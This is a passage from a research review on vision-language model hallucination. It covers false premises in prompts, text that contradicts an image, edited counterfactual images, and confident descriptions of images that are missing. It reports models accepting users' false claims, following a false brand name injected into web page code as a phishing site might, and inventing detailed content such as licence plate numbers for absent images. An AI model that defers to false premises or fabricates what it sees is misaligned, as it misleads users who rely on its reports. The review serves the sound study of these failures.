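| InstructBLIP-13B | 38.5% | 80.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.1% | 89.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-13B had almost the same accuracy, but InstructBLIP recognised more of the cropped objects and its answers followed the statements more often. Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised about as many cropped objects as Claude Opus 4.6, but its PriorRobust was 28 points lower. The accuracy gap between these two models therefore has more to do with how they respond to the statements than with how well they recognise an object in close-up.

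PerceptionAbility covers only objects that are present, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100. PriorRobust includes the neutral question about the full scene, so a model with poor perception also loses points there. The scenes are artificial, although Wang and colleagues found the same trends in a set based on 50 real photographs.

They also tested the two changes together on four sizes of InternVL2.5. Cropping the picture reduced the number of missed objects at every level of certainty, and more certain statements increased it in every view. For most sizes, the statements added about as many errors in the cropped views as in the full picture, so better visual evidence did not make the models much less sensitive to the statements.

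### Asking for four waterlilies when there are three

A prompt can also include a false claim as part of a request. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, using counting tasks so they could control how wrong the claim was. They tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters.

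First they asked a neutral question, "How many waterlilies are there in the image?", and kept only the images the model counted correctly. Then they asked the model to describe between one and five more objects than the image showed, as in "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three. They scored an answer as an error if the model accepted the false number. In some of these answers, it described the extra flower in detail.

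When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, and they accepted the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. When it showed more than four, they accepted the false number up to 80% to 90% of the time, regardless of how far off it was, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

Rudman and colleagues think that the models are more likely to accept a false number when their own count is less certain. On the neutral question, the models gave the correct number a high probability for up to four objects. Beyond four, that probability dropped and nearby numbers became more probable. The link between the probability of the correct number and accepting the false one was moderate for Janus-Pro and Qwen2-VL (correlations of 0.46 and 0.37) but weak for LLaVA-OneVision (0.10), so uncertainty is only part of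 the explanation.

#### Switching off attention heads

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. To find out which heads spread the false number, Rudman and colleagues switched them off one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, which removes the head's information about the particular prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the false number to the true one, then switched off the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in each of the other models.

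| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the false number, before → after | 42.6% → 1.4% | 56.5% → 3.2% | 64.1% → 10.2% |
| Gave the true number, before → after | 45.7% → 77.8% | 37.7% → 70.7% | 30.5% → 70.9% |
| Correct on the neutral question, before → after | 76.9% → 81.2% | 78.5% → 79.3% | 80.3% → 79.4% |

The paper's summary states that this reduces the errors "by at least 40%", which undersells the result for counting. The drop is at least 40 percentage points, and in relative terms the false number became 84% to 97% less common. Accuracy on the neutral question barely changed in two models and improved in LLaVA-OneVision, so the intervention didn't damage ordinary counting. (This last row is below 100% because it must include images that the models miscounted from the start.)

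The same heads also affected responses to false colours. Given a yellow banana and the prompt "Describe the purple banana", LLaVA-OneVision accepted the false colour 99% of the time before the change and 5% after it. The rate fell from 80% to 20% for Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% for Janus-Pro. Some of the improvement came from answers that mentioned no colour at all, which made up 16% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers after the change.

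Many of the heads are in the first layer of the language model, including seven of LLaVA-OneVision's top ten and five of Qwen2-VL's. These two models have different vision encoders but the same language model, Qwen2. They share their two most influential heads and half of their top ten. This suggests that the copying comes from the language model and that training on images did not remove it.

After the change, all three models also gave image tokens more attention. In the most affected layer, this attention rose by 12 percentage points for LLaVA-OneVision and about 4 to 5 for the others. But the models stopped copying in different ways. Janus-Pro, for example, switched from the digits in the prompt to numbers written as words, while Qwen2-VL more often kept using digits but corrected the number. The same few heads may not exist in much larger models, and Rudman and colleagues don't claim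 that they do.

### Text that contradicts the image

In both of these studies the false claim comes from the person asking, but it can also come from other text, such as a caption or the code of a web page. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten VLMs a question, an image and a passage of text. The passage supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant to the question. Before the passage, they put a sentence warning the model that the text might contain errors.

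Their main measure is the text preference ratio. They first recorded the model's answer from the image alone and from the text alone, and kept only the cases where these differed. The ratio is then:

text preference ratio = answers matching the text-only answer / answers matching either one

Adding false text lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7% on VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 70.8%, and Claude Sonnet's rose from 66.9% to 68.2%. The table compares VQAv2 with questions about documents (DocVQA) and mathematical figures (MathVista). Each cell gives accuracy without added text, followed by the text preference ratio when the text was false.

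| Model | VQAv2 | DocVQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67%, 10% | 87%, 3% | 56%, 29% |
| GPT-4o | 78%, 27% | 85%, 18% | 59%, 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86%, 29% | 91%, 37% | 55%, 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79%, 86% | 54%, 88% | 36%, 84% |

Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o followed false text more often on tasks that were harder for them without the text, which fits the counting results. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed false text about equally often on all three tasks, even though its accuracy without text varied by more than 40 points. Difficult images alone therefore can't explain its preference for text.

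Deng and colleagues also inserted a false brand name into a web page's code, as a phishing site might, and had the models identify the brand from the code and a screenshot. Molmo-7B's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet were unaffected. Telling a model which input to trust made little difference on VQAv2. Qwen2-VL-7B's preference for text was 16.8% with an instruction to focus on the text and 14.2% with one to focus on the image. Larger language models reduced the preference for text somewhat, and placing the text before the image increased it.

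### False premises over several turns

People often ask several questions about the same picture, which gives early mistakes a chance to affect later answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this with a method called CEDI. A second model, such as GPT-4o, plays a user with a goal, such as finding a parking space. It knows what is in the image from a scene graph and chooses among four types of question:

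- regular questions about what is there
- follow-ups on the model's earlier answers
- questions about whether a plausible but absent object is there, as in POPE's adversarial version
- questions with a false premise, such as "What is the man using to eat the cake?" when there is no man

The false-premise questions had the highest rate of hallucination per turn, but they didn't cause most of the errors. Removing them and the questions about absent objects lowered the share of object mentions that were wrong only from 48.6% to 45.2%, averaged over three models. When the same models wrote captions, the share was 29.1%.

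Some of the difference between conversations and captions comes from the number and type of questions. To isolate the effect of the conversation, Li, Wang and colleagues converted claims from each conversation into separate yes/no questions and put them to the same model. The two smaller models were less accurate in conversation than on the separate questions, with InternVL3-8B scoring 58.5% compared with 61.7%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 58.4% compared with 66.9%. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, so this comparison gives little sign that conversation affects stronger models.

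Earlier turns do seem to have some effect on the error rate. When the models could not see the previous turns, 21–25% of the objects they mentioned after the opening turns were wrong. When they could see those turns, the rate started near 26%, rose to 30–32% in the first third of the conversation and then levelled off. The models tended to repeat and elaborate on their earlier claims, much as one wrong word in a caption can lead to others. They also sometimes replaced a correct detail, such as a colour, with a wrong one when the user questioned it.

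### Failure to see or deference to the user

Two simple explanations could account for a model describing a fourth waterlily. It may be unable to tell how many there are, in which case the prompt is the best information it has. Or it may have the right number and defer to the user anyway.

Rudman and colleagues provide the best evidence against a simple failure of perception. The models they tested had already counted the objects correctly when asked a neutral question, and switching off a few attention heads recovered the true number in most cases without any new training. The visual information must therefore have been present in the model even when it answered wrongly. The correct counts alone would be weaker evidence, because a model can count correctly with low confidence.

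But perception still matters. The models accepted false numbers far more often when there were more objects to count, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet relied more on false text when the images were harder. These results suggest that models weigh the text against the image, and follow the text more often when the visual evidence is weak. DO-Bench supports this less clearly, because cropping the image lowered the error rate but didn't generally shrink the effect of the statements.

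Whether this is deference to the user in particular is much less clear. The models in DO-Bench made more errors when the user sounded more certain, and those in CEDI sometimes abandoned correct details under questioning, as models that deferred to people would. But many models also followed Deng and colleagues' false passages, which came with a warning, and the false brand names, which came from a web page. The first-layer heads also seem to copy numbers and colours from the prompt before the model has combined them with much information from the image. "Copying from the text" therefore describes the behaviour better than "deference", at least for the three models in which Rudman and colleagues found such heads.

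When prompted to "Describe the four waterlilies", a model trained to follow instructions may produce four descriptions because the prompt asked for four. A cleaner test would present the same false number as the user's opinion, as a caption and as text from a web page, and compare how often the model accepts it.

### The best current models

Models have little room left to improve on neutral questions about common objects. *SpecLook* reports that 98.0% of the POPE answers its method accepted after a single view were correct by RePOPE's labels, and those answers came from small open models. False statements remain harder. DO-Bench is the most informative test of frontier models here, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all did far better on it than the open models. Its results predate the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

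More recently, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested perception in general in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four similar versions, and tested 18 models. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four versions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%.

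Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses. Neither benchmark focuses on absent objects or false prompts. But if the newest models, like the older ones, follow false prompts more often when the visual evidence is weak, then false prompts should mislead a model most on images it reads correctly on only some tries. Repeating the waterlily experiment on those images would test this.

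## Images in which an object has been replaced, removed or altered

Most of the tests so far keep the photograph and change the words, which can let a model find the answer from the words alone, as happened on FOIL-COCO. Editing the image and keeping the question the same avoids this problem. Replacing a skier with a bear, for example, changes the right answer to "Is there a person?" from "yes" to "no", so a model that answers correctly for both versions more often than chance must have used the image.

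An edit also helps to show which part of the image affected the model's answer. Unlike two photographs of different ski slopes, which differ in many ways, an original and its edited copy should differ in only one object. If the answer changes, that object is probably the reason. But editing software can leave smudges and stray shadows or distort nearby objects, and a model may react to those instead.

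Comparing the original and edited images guards against text cues only when the edit changes the right answer. If a bear replaces a skier but the skis remain, a program that always answers "yes" gets "Are there skis?" right for both images. Researchers ask such questions to find out whether a model needs to see the skier to report the skis.

### Replacing the skier with a bear

Xu and colleagues built Causal-HalBench, the source of the bear example, to measure co-occurrence bias. They made each edited image from a COCO photograph in five steps.

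1. Take one labelled object as the target, such as the person.
2. Draw a context object that will stay in the image, favouring objects that often appear with the target. In the skiing photograph, the backpack had a 59% chance and the skis 41%, and the draw picked the skis.
3. List the objects that appear least often with the context object. Gemini, Google's VLM, picks the one that best suits the target's place, in this case a bear.
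4. Have Gemini describe the original scene, then rewrite the description with a bear in place of the person.
5. Outline the person and widen the outline so that it no longer has a human shape. An image generator called FLUX then fills the area to match the new description, a technique known as inpainting.

After discarding poor results by hand, Xu and colleagues had 1,387 edited images from 757 originals. They asked yes/no questions about the context object (skis), the new object (a bear) and absent objects that often appear with the target (such as a snowboard). From the answers they calculated three scores:

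CAC = accuracy on context objects in the originals − accuracy on them in the edited images

AAC = accuracy on absent objects in the edited images − accuracy on them in the originals

CHR = 1 − accuracy on new objects in the edited images

When the person is removed from the image, CAC (contextual object accuracy change) is high if a model stops reporting the skis, and AAC (absent object accuracy change) is high if it stops reporting a snowboard that isn't there. The name "counterfactual object hallucination rate" (CHR) is misleading because the right answer to "Is there a bear?" is "yes", so every error that CHR counts is a missed object. A model that answered "yes" to every question would have a perfect CHR of zero.

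The table shows six of the nine models tested, with error rates calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Missed context objects, before → after | False "yes" on absent objects, before → after | Missed new objects (CHR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 9.1% → 13.6% | 18.9% → 17.8% | 6.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0% → 14.4% | 24.8% → 14.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 24.5% | 9.0% → 7.5% | 12.4% |
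| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1% → 26.2% | 12.6% → 12.3% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% → 31.8% | 2.4% → 1.9% | 27.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1% → 13.9% | 27.6% → 20.5% | 29.3% |

Across all nine models, accuracy on context objects fell by 1.8 to 8.1 points. Xu and colleagues call nearly all of these values high and take them to confirm that the models are generally vulnerable to learned associations. Every model did worse on context objects without the object that usually appears with them, which supports this conclusion, but most of the drops are small. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already missed 30.0% of the context objects in the unedited photographs, and the edit added about 25 misses in 1,387 questions.

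Some of the drop may also come from damage to the image. The skis touch the person, so a widened outline of the person can easily cover part of the skis, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inpainting may disrupt context objects. They could measure this damage by replacing the person with a different person using the same software. Any drop in accuracy on the skis would then come from the editing, not from the person's absence.

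The results for absent objects are better evidence of co-occurrence bias, at least in two models. When the target was gone, false "yes" answers fell from 24.8% to 14.6% for Kimi-VL and from 27.6% to 20.5% for InternVL2.5. In the other seven models, accuracy on absent objects changed by less than 3 points. Kimi-VL's drop is unlikely to come from a tendency to answer "no" more often when an image looks odd, because it still answered "yes" for 92.6% of the new objects. In any model, such a tendency would raise both CAC and AAC.

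CHR gives little evidence that models overlook objects because they are out of place. Six of the nine models missed the new objects less often than ordinary context objects in the original photographs. This comparison is rough because context objects may be smaller and some of COCO's labels are wrong, whereas people checked the new objects by hand. InternVL2.5 is the clearest exception, missing 29.3% of the new objects but 11.1% of the original context objects.

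Xu and colleagues also suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to learned associations, citing Qwen2.5-VL. Its CHR is four times LLaVA-NeXT's, but its accuracy on context objects changed less than any other model's, and its accuracy on absent objects changed by only half a point. Qwen2.5-VL seems biased against answering "yes" about any object, expected or not.

### Removing an object

Removing an object makes only one change to an image, while replacing it makes two, because one object disappears and another appears. The crudest way to remove an object is to cover it with a black patch, but the patch is obvious in the image. *BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) fills the gap with background instead.

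The edited images came from 500 COCO photographs. For each removal, software outlined every object of one type, widened the outlines and filled in the areas inside them. People then checked the results, because the automatic outlines missed shadows and sometimes parts of the object. Both people and models can infer from a leftover tail, for instance, that there used to be a cat. Annotators repaired such images by hand or discarded them, which left 1,727 edited images and 26,118 image-question pairs.

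BEAF scores the answers before and after the edit together. Suppose the edit removes the backpack from the skiing photograph and the question is "Is there a backpack?" There are four possible results, shown here with invented counts for 100 such questions:

| Answer before → after | BEAF's name | Example count |
|---|---|---|
| Yes → no | True understanding (TU) | 60 |
| Yes → yes | Positive stubbornness (SBp) | 25 |
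| No → no | Negative stubbornness (SBn) | 12 |
| No → yes | Ignorance (IG) | 3 |

Each score is the percentage of removed-object questions with that result, so the four add up to 100. In this example, 157 of the 200 separate answers are correct, an ordinary accuracy of 78.5%, but the model followed the change in only 60% of cases. The difference can be much larger. Because "no" is the right answer to 68% of BEAF's questions, a program that always said "no" would score 68% on accuracy and zero on true understanding.

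A fifth score, indecision (ID), covers the objects that the edit left alone:

ID = 100 × (answers that changed from right to wrong + answers that changed from wrong to right) / all questions about untouched objects

Moon and colleagues tested LLaVA, InstructBLIP, Shikra and mPLUG-Owl, and concluded that some answers counted as correct on earlier benchmarks may be hallucinations. If a model says there is a backpack both before and after the backpack is removed, its first answer is correct but is poor evidence that the answer depended on the backpack in the image. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) summarises BEAF as finding that models often respond as if the removed object were still there.

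Indecision (ID) also helps to interpret the small changes in Causal-HalBench. Moon and colleagues treat a changed answer about an untouched object as a sign of random answering, but co-occurrence bias could also cause it, for example if a model stops reporting the skis when the person is no longer in the image. Whatever the cause, ID counts changes in both directions, whereas CAC gives only the net difference. If 6% of answers went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, ID would be 10% but CAC only 2 points. Many more answers could therefore have changed than the small CAC values suggest.

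### Adding a leg to a dog

The edits in Causal-HalBench and BEAF change which objects are in a scene. Other researchers keep the subject and alter one of its best-known features, which produces a counterfactual image, one that contradicts common knowledge about the subject. A model that recognises a dog and relies on what it learned about dogs in training will answer that it has four legs, even if the picture shows five.

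Vo and colleagues made 1,392 test images on seven topics. For the animal images, Gemini 2.0 Flash generated pictures of 91 species and added one leg to each, and people kept only those in which the extra leg was clear. The five models tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) all scored 100% when asked to identify and count features of unaltered subjects.

On yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the five models again scored 100% on the originals but averaged 25.11% on the edited images. These scores alone could reflect a habit of saying "yes", since the right answer was always "yes" for an original and "no" for an edited image. The counting questions remove that possibility. This table gives the average results of the five models on the six counting topics:

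| Topic | Edit | Correct count | Expected but wrong count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | Extra stripe, circle or other element | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

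The published average across all seven topics, 17.05%, is higher than most of these figures because it includes optical illusions. The models scored 50.87% on the illusions, half of which were unaltered, and 23.74% on the altered ones alone.

Vo and colleagues drew the patterned grids from scratch, so the models could not have memorised them. One cell might contain two circles where the surrounding pattern suggests three. The models often gave the number that fitted the pattern, which shows that their errors can come from the rest of the image as well as from their training.

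When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of wrong answers that gave the expected count fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. They conclude that the background prompts the models to give the familiar answer. That is part of the explanation, but other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, which suggests that the models also had trouble counting.

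The logo results come from a deliberately difficult version of the task. In early trials, some models, including o4-mini, correctly counted four stripes on an altered Adidas logo against a white background. The researchers then put the logos on shoes and cars, where they are smaller and the surroundings are familiar. The 6.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well models read a logo shown by itself.

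Newer models improved unevenly. GPT-5 averaged 30.72% across the seven topics and counted chess pieces correctly 84.72% of the time, but scored 4.76% on animal legs. Grok-4 averaged 17.71%, below o4-mini's 20.25%.

### CounterCount and models from 2026

Some of these tasks involve large numbers. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, so a model might miss an added line because it can't count that high. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) keeps most counts small to reduce this problem. It covers 379 subjects with 554 pairs of generated images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People checked every pair and had failed images regenerated.

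The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions with four answer options. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the original images and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores come from majority votes among 25 people, so a single person would probably do slightly worse.

On the edited images, the models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers and some other wrong number in 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with the third expected if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. When the models had to give a number without being shown options, the usual count still made up about 74% of their errors.

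Accuracy on original images predicted accuracy on edited images poorly. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on originals, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on edited images. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on edited images. Larger models generally did better within each open family except Gemma 3, where accuracy fell with size.

Alzahrani and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in the main test, so these results don't show the best that 2026 models can do. When they turned it on for four open models, accuracy on the edited images rose by an average of only 3.8 points. They did not report the same test for GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5, neither of which is among the strongest models of late 2026.

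#### What triggers the usual count

Alzahrani and colleagues suspected that the models recognise a subject and then recall its usual count. To check whether the name in the question triggered this recall, they first replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal". This made almost no difference, so the models must have been recognising the subject from the image.

They then made the subject harder to recognise by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Accuracy on edited images rose by 4.3 points, and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 4.8 points. Both changes fit their explanation but are small compared with the 42-point gap between originals and edited images. Blurring may not hide the subject well enough, since an unblurred feather or hoof still identifies the kind of animal.

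A warning that some images had unrealistic counts also raised the models' accuracy by 4.3 points, but only to 53.8%. People scored about the same with or without it. The models evidently had some ability to count more carefully when prompted.

### Blue strawberries

When an image contradicts what models learned in training, they don't always answer from their training. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a set of images with altered colours and sizes, such as a blue strawberry and a fly larger than a strawberry. The researchers changed colours by adjusting the hue inside an object's outline, which preserves its texture and shading. The colour set has 575 original and 575 edited images, and the size set has 877 of each.

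They asked three models of about 7 billion parameters each two questions per image. "What color is this strawberry?" asks about the picture, so the right answer changes with the edit. "What color are most strawberries?" asks about the world, so the right answer is "red" whatever the picture shows. These are the accuracies on the colour set:

| Model | "This", original | "This", edited | "Most", original | "Most", edited |
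|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

When the question used "this", the edit lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 4.2 points, and many of the remaining errors were disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange. The size questions gave a similar result, with drops of about 4 to 8 points. When the question used "most", the models often answered "blue", following the image when they should have used general knowledge. This is the opposite of the mistake in the leg-counting tests.

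These models are older and smaller than most of those that miscounted legs, so weaker vision in small models can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from the tasks. Colour covers the whole object, while a fifth leg is one small part among several similar ones. The strawberries were also shown on plain white backgrounds, which probably helped the models, as removing the background did in Vo and colleagues' tests.

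The question's neutral wording also matters. In the earlier false-prompt experiments, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro usually accepted the claim that a yellow banana was purple. Models from the same families can therefore report a strawberry's unusual colour when it is clear in the image, but still adopt a false colour stated in the prompt.

### Checking other causes before blaming the language prior

A wrong answer about an altered image has several possible causes besides a language prior. The model may not recognise the subject, or it may see the alteration but avoid statements that contradict common sense. It can also answer correctly for the wrong reason, if it never knew the usual fact and so had no expectation to overcome. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *VLind-Bench*, test for these possibilities first. One of their images shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, and a model has to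 pass four stages:

1. **Knowledge.** Given a normal picture and told to use common sense, the model has to accept that the statue holds a torch and reject that it holds a sword.
2. **Perception.** Given the altered picture, it has to accept that the Statue of Liberty is there and reject that an umbrella is.
3. **Willingness to contradict common sense.** It receives the altered picture with a written description of the sword, and has to judge the torch and sword statements by that description.
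4. **Language prior.** It has to judge the same two statements from the altered picture alone.

A model passes a stage only if it judges both statements correctly, so always answering "true" fails. The final score is:

language prior score = items passed at stage 4 / items that passed stages 1 to 3

A high score means the model relied less on its language prior. The benchmark has 302 scenarios and 2,274 altered images. DALL-E 3 generated the images, and at least two of three reviewers approved each one. The table compares the final score with plain accuracy at stage 4, which includes items that failed the earlier checks.

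| Model | Plain accuracy at stage 4 | Language prior score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 66.4% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 46.7% | 58.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.9% | 42.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 21.0% | 14.6% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B had almost the same accuracy across all items, but LLaVA scored nearly three times as high on items where checks showed that the model had the necessary knowledge and was willing to contradict common sense. Many of LLaVA's failures therefore came from missing knowledge or from a reluctance to contradict common sense. This comparison covers only about a quarter of the items for LLaVA and about a sixth for InstructBLIP.

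The perception check covers only the statue, not the sword. A model that recognises the statue but can't make out what is in its hand would pass stage 2, default to a torch at stage 4, and lose points for relying on a language prior when the main problem was poor perception. Adding a statement such as "There is a sword" to the check would catch some of these cases.

Other items require inference as well as perception. In one, a gummy bear on a seesaw lifts a metal filing cabinet, and the model has to infer that the gummy bear is heavier. GPT-4o's language prior score was 61.0% on questions about weight, compared with 89.8% overall, and OmniLMM's was zero, compared with 81.4% overall. Some of those failures may come from an inability to interpret the seesaw.

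### Could bad editing explain the errors?

Editing an image may leave traces that affect a model's answer separately from the intended alteration. For example, an added fifth leg might be blurred or partly merged with another leg. The artificial look of the whole picture might also confuse a model trained mostly on photographs.

Human results largely rule out the first problem for altered subjects. Vo and colleagues showed animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. People counted the legs of altered animals correctly 93.75% of the time after 2 seconds and 50% of the time after 0.2 seconds. The five models were correct 2.1% of the time, but only the people chose from a list of answers. CounterCount gave people and models the same answer options and still found a gap of 48 points.

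People could tolerate flaws that cause a model to fail, so their success doesn't settle the second problem. The flags are better evidence because they were drawn with code rather than an image generator, and the models still counted correctly only 9.3% of the time. Vo and colleagues also found that models did not do consistently better on images made by their own company's generator. Raising the longest side of the images from 384 to 1,152 pixels improved average accuracy by less than 3 points.

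Some other models did well on the altered animals. Moondream-2B, a small model whose counting mode marks each item with a point, counted 74.4% of the legs correctly. Molmo-72B was 90.1% accurate on the animal questions where it used pointing. So the extra legs must be clear enough for a VLM to count.

Causal-HalBench has weaker protection against editing flaws. Xu and colleagues cropped each edited area and used CLIP to compare it with short captions. Similarity to the old object's name fell from 26.5 to 22.4, and similarity to the new one's rose from 20.6 to 27.5, which confirms that the inserted objects are recognizable. But CAC depends on context objects, such as the skis beside the bear, and the crop test doesn't check whether the edit damaged them. Bad editing is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the small drop on context objects, though it explains little of the failure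 on five-legged dogs.

### Could the models just be bad at counting?

A model can score perfectly on unaltered animals without being able to count legs, since it can answer "four" from memory. Poor counting also clearly contributes to the errors on altered images. In CounterCount, accuracy on edited images was 69% when the right answer was two, but only 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the original images didn't decline with larger numbers, presumably because the models could recall the answers.

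Most of the wrong answers give the usual count, whereas poor counting alone would produce errors scattered around the right number. Models gave the usual count in 64% to 67% of cases where the edit removed parts, compared with 22% to 36% where it added them. The results for removed parts are even harder to explain by poor counting, because a dog that has lost a leg has fewer legs to count, which should make the task easier. One reason may be that a model assumes the missing leg is hidden behind the others. That would still be an answer based on what dogs usually have, and people looking at the same images rarely made the mistake.

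A third possibility combines the two explanations. A model that can't count the legs reliably may fall back on the usual number, which is a sensible guess for ordinary photographs because most dogs have four legs. Its wrong answers would then match the usual count, even though it hadn't ignored a clear view of the fifth leg.

Vo and colleagues tried to separate these cases using a version of LLaVA-OneVision with a small language model (0.5 billion parameters). They trained a simple classifier on the vision encoder's output to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The full model scored 49.71%, about what guessing would score, and reported four legs for nearly every five-legged animal. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

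The classifier may have had an easier task than the full model, though. It trained on thousands of labelled examples, and if only the five-legged animals had been edited, it could have learned to recognise traces of editing instead of legs. Plain rectangles avoid this problem because they involve no editing. The classifier could tell four rectangles from five 99.42% of the time, but the full model could do so only 65.52% of the time. This small model therefore made poor use of what its encoder had captured, even without a familiar subject to suggest an answer. Prior knowledge better explains the further 16-point drop in its score when the shapes were the legs of a familiar animal.

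## Questions asked with no image at all

If a model receives the question "What is the person carrying?" without an image, any visual detail in its answer is invented, so there is no need to check the answer against a photograph. This also happens in ordinary use, for example when an upload fails, and the user may never notice if the reply reads like a normal description.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as an answer that describes a non-existent image without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image is missing. This differs from object hallucination in photo captioning, where the model receives a picture but mentions an object that isn't in it.

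### The 200 questions of Phantom-0

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent each question with no image and no further instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to questions that also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

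On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

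The judge may inflate the rate somewhat. It would count a reply as a mirage if the reply gave general advice about reading X-rays without mentioning that the X-ray was missing, even though such a reply describes no image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports an audit in which people labelled 420 replies and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, judged them using Asadi and colleagues' instructions. The model flagged 96% of the mirages people identified, but only 48% of the replies it flagged were mirages according to people. The audit is a harder test of the judge than Phantom-0 would be, because some of its questions came with the wrong image, and this judge counts even an accurate description of a wrong image as a mirage.

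### Prompts that raise the rate

Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a type of instruction common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." This raised the mirage rate for nearly every model, in most cases to between 90% and 100%. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question also raised the rates sharply. The models detected the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interface, but the attachment line removed much of that difference.

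Both additions imply that there is an image, and the attachment line is false. The results therefore resemble those for prompts that name an absent object, where many models also answered as if the prompt described the picture correctly.

Telling a model to answer directly can have the same effect. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions paired with a black image, a wrong image from the same field or an unrelated image. An instruction to answer directly raised the overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. In a larger test without that instruction, the rate was 73.9% for black images, 37.5% for wrong images from the same field and 23.7% for unrelated ones. The judge in these tests had information about what each image showed, so it did not penalise accurate descriptions of unrelated images. This may partly explain why black images had the highest rate.

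Across ten open models, the overall rate ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, it fell from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 28.1% at 72 billion. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest versions of some models did worse, with higher rates than older versions.

### Why models fill the gap

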